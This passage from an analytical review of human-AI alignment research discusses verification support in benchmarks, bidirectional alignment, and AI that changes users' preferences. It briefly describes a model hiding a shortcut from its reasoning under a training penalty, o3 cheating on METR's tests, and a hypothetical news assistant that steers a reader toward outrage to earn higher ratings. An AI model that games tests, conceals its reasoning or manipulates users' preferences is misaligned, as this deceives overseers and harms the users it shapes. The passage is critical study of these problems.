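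The lesson for process supervision is limited because Lightman's team rewarded correct steps and used the scores to choose between finished solutions, whereas Google's penalty discouraged the model from admitting to something it was still doing. Developers who train on reasoning need to know whether they are encouraging correct steps or concealment. Users can still find mistakes in the reasoning, but if it doesn't mention a shortcut, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't take one.

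### Measuring support for verification

Vishwarupe and colleagues examined whether benchmarks measure any of this. They argue that deployed behaviour (B) is a function of the model's weights (M), the scaffold (S) and the context of use (C), or B = f(M, S, C). Suppose two hospitals use the same model, but only one has a scaffold that makes it ask about a patient's other medicines before answering. Testing the model alone would not show this difference.

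Two outside coders scored 16 benchmarks on eight aspects of interaction, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). The set included TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods; Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers; and four benchmarks designed around interaction. All 16 scored 0 for verification support. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools and follow company policies, scored above 0 for letting users steer the process, and it got a 1. The coders' chance-corrected agreement was high, at 0.87 out of 1.

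The finding that all sixteen benchmarks scored 0 depends partly on strict scoring. One coder gave a 1 to HELM, a broad suite of evaluations, for its measures of explanation. The other gave it a 0 because those measures serve researchers and not users, and 0 became the final score. Benchmarks also got no credit for written reasoning unless they tested whether it helped a user. The sixteen benchmarks also cover only part of the literature. Wen's team directly measured whether people could tell right outputs from wrong ones, but did so in a one-off experiment rather than a test that developers routinely run on new models.

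The clarification scores in the previous section come from the team's second study. Besides the 12 vague requests, it included three complete ones as controls, which made 180 transcripts in all on medical, legal and technical questions. The fourth system prompt told the model to state its uncertainty and assumptions and to suggest ways of checking the answer. The coders, who did not know which prompt had produced which transcript, also scored verification support. These are the averages for the vague requests:

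| Model | Plain prompt | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Support verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The verification prompt raised Claude to the maximum score on all 12 requests but did not change GPT-4o's average. Llama scored highest with the plain prompt, though with so few requests the differences between its scores could be due to chance.

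Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the top score with an answer about taking potassium alongside the blood-pressure drug lisinopril. The answer gives a moderate confidence level, assumes that the patient has no hidden kidney problem, recommends a blood test and lists when the advice would be wrong. The example comes from GPT-4o, although that model did not respond to the verification prompt in the blinded test. The example was not part of that test, but it suggests that GPT-4o can produce such answers in some conditions.

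No users took part in the study, so it doesn't show that anyone checked an answer more accurately. The verification prompt also asked for the features that the coders were scoring, so Claude's score of 2.00 mainly shows that it followed the instruction. A wrong answer could also score 2 if it listed assumptions and suggested a blood test, and evidence that the model had made up often persuaded Wen's evaluators. A better test would give people a mix of right and wrong answers, with and without the added support, and count how many wrong ones they accepted.

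Vishwarupe and colleagues call verification support a prerequisite for scalable oversight, because people can't supervise a system that doesn't show them the evidence for its claims. This is the strongest link between the two fields on this topic. Users and overseers both need the evidence and a way to check whether it is genuine.

### Gulfs that design may not close

Norman meant designers to be able to close the original gulfs of execution and evaluation. Terry and colleagues concede that all three of their gulfs may be impossible to close, even in principle, once AI systems are sufficiently advanced. A very general system may be unable to show the user everything it can do. Even experts can't interpret most of what happens inside a neural network, so the Process Gulf may stay open without enormous advances in interpretability. As systems exceed human abilities, many users may be unable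 to fully verify or understand the results of many tasks. Terry and colleagues therefore aim to make each gulf as small as possible by changing both models and interfaces.

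## Bidirectional alignment and the exchange between the two communities

Better models and interfaces narrow the gulfs from the AI's side. Users can also narrow them by learning what a system does well, when to doubt it and how to work with it. In the bidirectional framework, this learning is half of alignment.

### Two directions and four questions

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) describes two connected processes. Aligning AI to humans means training, steering and customising AI according to what people specify. Aligning humans to AI means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to it. "Humans" includes people who are affected by an AI system but never use it, such as a job applicant whose CV an algorithm screens. Terry and his co-authors consider only the person using the system.

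Each direction has two research questions:

| Direction | Question | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI to humans | Which values do researchers study, and how do people specify them? | Ratings, written principles, sketches, the options a user discards |
| AI to humans | How can developers build those values into AI? | Training data, customising a model for one group, evaluation |
| Humans to AI | How might people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI? | AI literacy, explanations, deciding when to rely on an answer |
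| Humans to AI | How do people and society change their behaviour in response? | AI tutors, working with an AI partner, effects on jobs, regulation |

Terry's three objectives fall on both sides of this table. Specification alignment mostly adapts the AI to the user, while evaluation alignment, which helps people check and understand an output, is closer to the third question. Shen and colleagues use "interactive alignment" more narrowly than Terry does, for methods that let users customise a model's values, for instance by correcting it in real time.

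Terry and his co-authors want AI to meet the user's goal for a task, whereas Shen and colleagues want it to align with human values, meaning that it does what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it. An app that lets someone secretly track a partner could do well on all three of Terry's objectives and still fail this moral standard.

### A review of 411 papers

The framework rests on a literature review. The team collected 34,213 papers, dated January 2019 to January 2024, mainly from large conferences in HCI, machine learning and natural language processing (NLP). A keyword search cut these to 2,136, and criteria about human values and human–AI interaction cut them to 411. Hua Shen, then at the University of Michigan, coded all 411, and twelve other researchers divided the same papers among themselves, so each paper had two coders. Their agreement was 0.78, not corrected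 for chance.

In research on aligning AI to humans, most papers had people state their values explicitly, for example by rating answers. Far fewer inferred values from behaviour or let users customise a finished model interactively, and automatic evaluation was much more common than evaluation by people. In research on aligning humans to AI, many studies explained a model's decisions but few taught people general skills for using AI. Most assumed that the AI was a less capable assistant, an assumption that has dated quickly. The team drew up a list of 69 human values and found some, including loyalty and protecting the environment, that no paper in the set had examined.

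The review also found that machine learning and NLP researchers mostly collected ratings, rankings and text, and turned them into training data. HCI researchers also collected sketches, locations and other signals, and analysed them to understand the people who produced them. An HCI study may therefore contain detailed evidence of what people want in a form that developers don't train on.

The review's selection rules excluded workshop papers and studies with no interaction between a person and an AI. An experiment on whether a model conceals its goals, run without human participants, would probably not have qualified. The review is therefore weak support for the claim that machine learning researchers often treat alignment as static and one-way.

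The framework is primarily the work of Shen, who led the project with Terry as one of eight advisors. The paper's statement of contributions credits Terry with providing arguments about the state of alignment research, helping to frame the objectives, and improving the definitions and data analysis. Three "project leading advisors" were more closely involved, among them Meredith Ringel Morris, who also co-wrote the interactive alignment paper.

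The final version, *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the position paper track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It argues that researchers should define "alignment" explicitly and in a way that allows for a changing, two-way relationship. The main gaps it identifies are in long-term interaction design, modelling human values and mutual understanding. It also replaces the phrase "aligning humans to AI" with "aligning humans with AI", which sounds less like asking people to conform.

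### Shared problems and a shared phrase

Shen and colleagues list five challenges for alignment. Three are familiar from technical research: specification gaming, scalable oversight, and the pair known as outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means giving a system the right objective. Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt that objective rather than a different one that happened to fit its training. The other two are that human values change and that advanced AI might seek power and threaten human survival.

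The review is least useful on inner alignment because it covers models' outputs but not their internal representations. Suppose that two coding assistants pass every test in training, but one has learned to write working code and the other to pass tests. Someone who sees only their outputs may be unable to tell them apart until a test is faulty.

Shen and colleagues go further in their plans for future research than in their review. They want researchers to compare a model's output with its internal activity, rather like a polygraph test, and they propose override controls and dashboards that warn people when an AI behaves abnormally. Technical researchers work on all of these, and HCI researchers could help with the dashboards in particular, since an operator must notice and understand a warning in time to act.

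The shared vocabulary can mislead. Shen and colleagues list the "Specification Game" as a future challenge, meaning the difficulty of fully stating people's values and building them into AI. Their remedies include better interfaces for drawing out those values, democratic methods for combining them, and the Bradley–Terry model for turning them into rewards. These would help when the objective is incomplete, but would do much less about a model like o3, which cheated in METR's tests and, when asked, said that the user would not have wanted it to.

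### Correcting beliefs and changing wants

Terry and colleagues write that alignment can be bidirectional, meaning that a system can correct what its user believes about it. One of their examples is Midjourney's "describe" command. The user uploads a picture, gets back four prompts that describe it, and learns from these prompts how to phrase requests. A belief about what a system can do is either true or false, so one can check whether the correction was right.

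"Aligning humans to AI" could also mean changing what people want. Suppose a user wants a TODO app with reminders. If the assistant explains that it can't build reminders, the user understands the assistant better but still wants reminders. If the assistant instead leaves them out every time and praises simple apps, the user may stop wanting them after a few months. The user and the AI would then agree, but we couldn't judge from facts about the software whether the change was good.

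Most of Shen and colleagues' second direction concerns people's beliefs and skills, such as learning to trust a system less after it makes mistakes. They do not propose that AI should change what people want, but they expect that using AI will alter people's values, and they suggest forecasting these changes so that models can adapt. A model that adapts this way follows the new values even if it helped cause them.

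*Co-Alignment* (2025) tests mutual adaptation as a training method. It reports a 46% improvement in how well the two partners worked together and a 23% gain in robustness in unfamiliar conditions. Signals that the partners developed themselves worked 84% better than hand-designed ones. However, the "humans" were simulated, and a simulated partner loses nothing by being changed. The method limits change using KL divergence, which RLHF also uses to keep a model close to its starting point. The paper acknowledges that such a limit doesn't settle how much influence AI should have on people's thinking.

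### Satisfying a user by changing them

If AI can change what people want, a system could look aligned because it has changed its users. Micah Carroll and colleagues formally modeled this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Shen presented it at a NeurIPS tutorial, *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025).

In the usual setup, a reward r(s, a) depends on the situation s and the action a. Carroll's team adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects their evaluation, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes r_θ(s, a), and the system's actions can change θ. The system can then earn more reward by serving the person better, or by moving them into a state where they score it higher.

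As an invented example, suppose a news assistant serves one reader for ten days. At first the reader scores a day of careful reporting at 5 and a day of outrage at 1. After two days of outrage, their tastes change, and they score outrage at 8 and careful reporting at 2. The totals depend on whose scores count:

| Scores used | Ten days of careful reporting | Ten days of outrage |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's scores on each day | 50 | 66 |
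| The original reader's scores | 50 | 10 |
| The changed reader's scores | 20 | 80 |

An assistant trained to maximise the reader's daily scores would choose content that provokes outrage, and the reader would sincerely report being satisfied. Using the reader's original scores avoids this, but would also count against a literature teacher whose student came to love poems that had first seemed dull. In the tutorial, Shen and colleagues ask which preferences an AI should optimise when a person's preferences change over time, and set out several competing notions of alignment.

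In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so alignment should govern how preferences develop instead of treating them as fixed targets. This approach at least acknowledges the influence, but someone then has to decide which way a person's preferences should develop. A system built to steer those preferences may also have more power over its users than one that influences them by accident.

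Shen and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. One of their reasons for choosing values over preferences is that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. But choosing values doesn't solve the problem if AI also changes people's values, as Shen and colleagues expect it to.

They also recommend that people think critically about AI, match their trust to its record, and audit systems after release. These are good defences against false beliefs. For example, someone who knows where a coding assistant tends to fail will check its work there.

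Critical thinking and calibrated trust are not enough to protect people from having their preferences influenced by an AI system. Critical thinking depends on a person's own judgement, which the system may already have changed. Someone whose news recommendations have led them to prefer outrageous stories might reflect carefully and still approve of that preference. Calibrated trust doesn't help much either, since every one of those stories could be true.

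Auditing is more promising because an outside auditor could record what people want before they use a system, then compare them later with similar people who never used it. That could reveal a change, but the framework doesn't give the auditor a way to decide whether the change was acceptable. One possible test is whether users would have agreed to the influence if someone had explained it beforehand. The poetry student probably would have agreed, but the news reader probably wouldn't have. The review found that researchers had done too little work on auditing AI for ethical values and on AI's effects on society.

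### Meetings since 2024

Shen and various colleagues have spent two years bringing HCI and machine learning researchers together. They explain why in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), their proposal for a workshop at CHI, the main HCI conference. The proposal names three machine learning workshops from 2024, on pluralistic alignment, human feedback and representation alignment, and describes the HCI community's voice as "notably absent". The organisers were arguing for their own workshop, so they had a reason to emphasise the gap.

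HCI researchers were working on the subject by then. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues won a best paper award at CHI in 2022 for Jury Learning, which Gordon later presented at the NeurIPS tutorial. It deals with disagreement among the people who label training data, for example over whether a comment is toxic. Developers usually take the majority label. With Jury Learning, the developer chooses the make-up of a jury, such as how many members should be parents, and a model predicts how each juror would label the comment. The system repeats this with other jurors who fit the description and takes the median verdict. Juries chosen by participants changed 14% of the classifications compared with a standard classifier. RLHF also averages over raters, and a similar interface would make developers choose openly whose views count.

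Two meetings on bidirectional alignment were held around the end of April 2025. According to the later proposal, the session at CHI, *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), drew more than 100 people and filled the room. The workshop of the same name at ICLR, a machine learning conference, received more than 100 submissions. Its description, *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), focuses on machine learning techniques that let AI adapt to people and to a changing world, so it covers the first direction more than the second. Been Kim, who worked with Terry on a 2019 study of tools for doctors, gave *Keynote 1* (2025).

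ICLR also hosted a workshop on a similar theme, *ICLR 2025 Workshop on Human-AI Coevolution* (Anthis, Asmar and colleagues, 2025). Its programme included a paper co-written by Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, both well known for technical alignment research. Diyi Yang, an advisor on the bidirectional paper, helped organise both workshops.

The NeurIPS tutorial on 2 December 2025 presented both fields to one audience, though in separate talks rather than as a joint method. Shen had 25 minutes for human roles and values in alignment, including the framework, and Gordon had 35 for differences between people's values. Adam Kalai of OpenAI had 35 for evaluation and oversight. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on AI safety, had 20 for a safety argument about "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

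HCI conferences gave the subject more room in 2026. CHI 2026 listed Shen's workshop and another on human expertise in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Shen's workshop was proposed as a three-hour event with keynotes by Lama Ahmad of OpenAI and Elizabeth Churchill, an HCI researcher. HCOMP, a conference that grew out of crowdsourcing research, has gone further and made human–AI complementarity and alignment its permanent theme, according to ACM HCOMP's *1st CFP*.

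The next meeting is due at NeurIPS on 11 December 2026. Its programme, *NeurIPS 2026 Workshop on Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems* (Shen, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), lists Bengio and the computer security researcher Dawn Song among the organisers. It has 38 entries by different groups of authors. One group includes Varad Vishwarupe, who used Terry's objectives to criticise AI benchmarks.

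Terry's known contribution to this exchange is through papers. He is not listed as an organiser of any of Shen's events, as a speaker or panellist at the tutorial, or as an author for December. Michael Xieyang Liu, who designed the spreadsheet tool that Terry and his co-authors discuss, helped organise both 2025 meetings on bidirectional alignment.

### Citations and borrowed ideas

The interactive and bidirectional papers cite each other. In their 2024 revision, Terry and colleagues credit Shen's team with the observation that alignment can run both ways, and recommend the team's review as a fuller survey. Shen's team quotes Terry's definition of alignment and cites the interactive paper on how hard it is for people to evaluate complex AI behaviour. But Terry and Morris co-wrote both papers, so these citations are weak evidence of exchange between the two fields.

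The links to technical researchers are better evidence of exchange. Terry and his co-authors cite DeepMind's work on specification gaming and an essay by Paul Christiano on what "AI alignment" means. They also thank Irving and Gabriel, which shows that they were in contact but not that they agreed. Shen's team mainly thanks HCI researchers.

In the more recent paper *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe and colleagues base their criticism of model-only testing on Terry's three objectives.

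*SPEAR* (2026), a position paper from October, extends the objectives to agents that plan, use tools and act for a user. It defines alignment as a process in which people and AI "develop, maintain, and repair" a shared understanding, along with appropriate agency and calibrated reliance. Repair matters more for agents because an agreement made at the start of a long task can break down halfway through. *SPEAR* also changes the meaning of evaluation alignment. Terry and his co-authors use the term for helping the user check a result, while *SPEAR* uses it for how people and agents agree on what counts as success. An agent that helps set the standard could suggest one that is easy to meet, a risk that Terry's version avoids.

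*Co-Constructing Alignment* asked people who use language models as research assistants to keep diaries of misalignment and then design ways of responding to it. They mostly described unexpected responses and breakdowns in the task or conversation, and rarely abstract ethical violations. These reports are closer to Terry's concern with the user's immediate goal than to Shen's concern with values. However, research assistance may give people few occasions to notice an ethical problem, and a user whose preferences had slowly changed would have had nothing to record.
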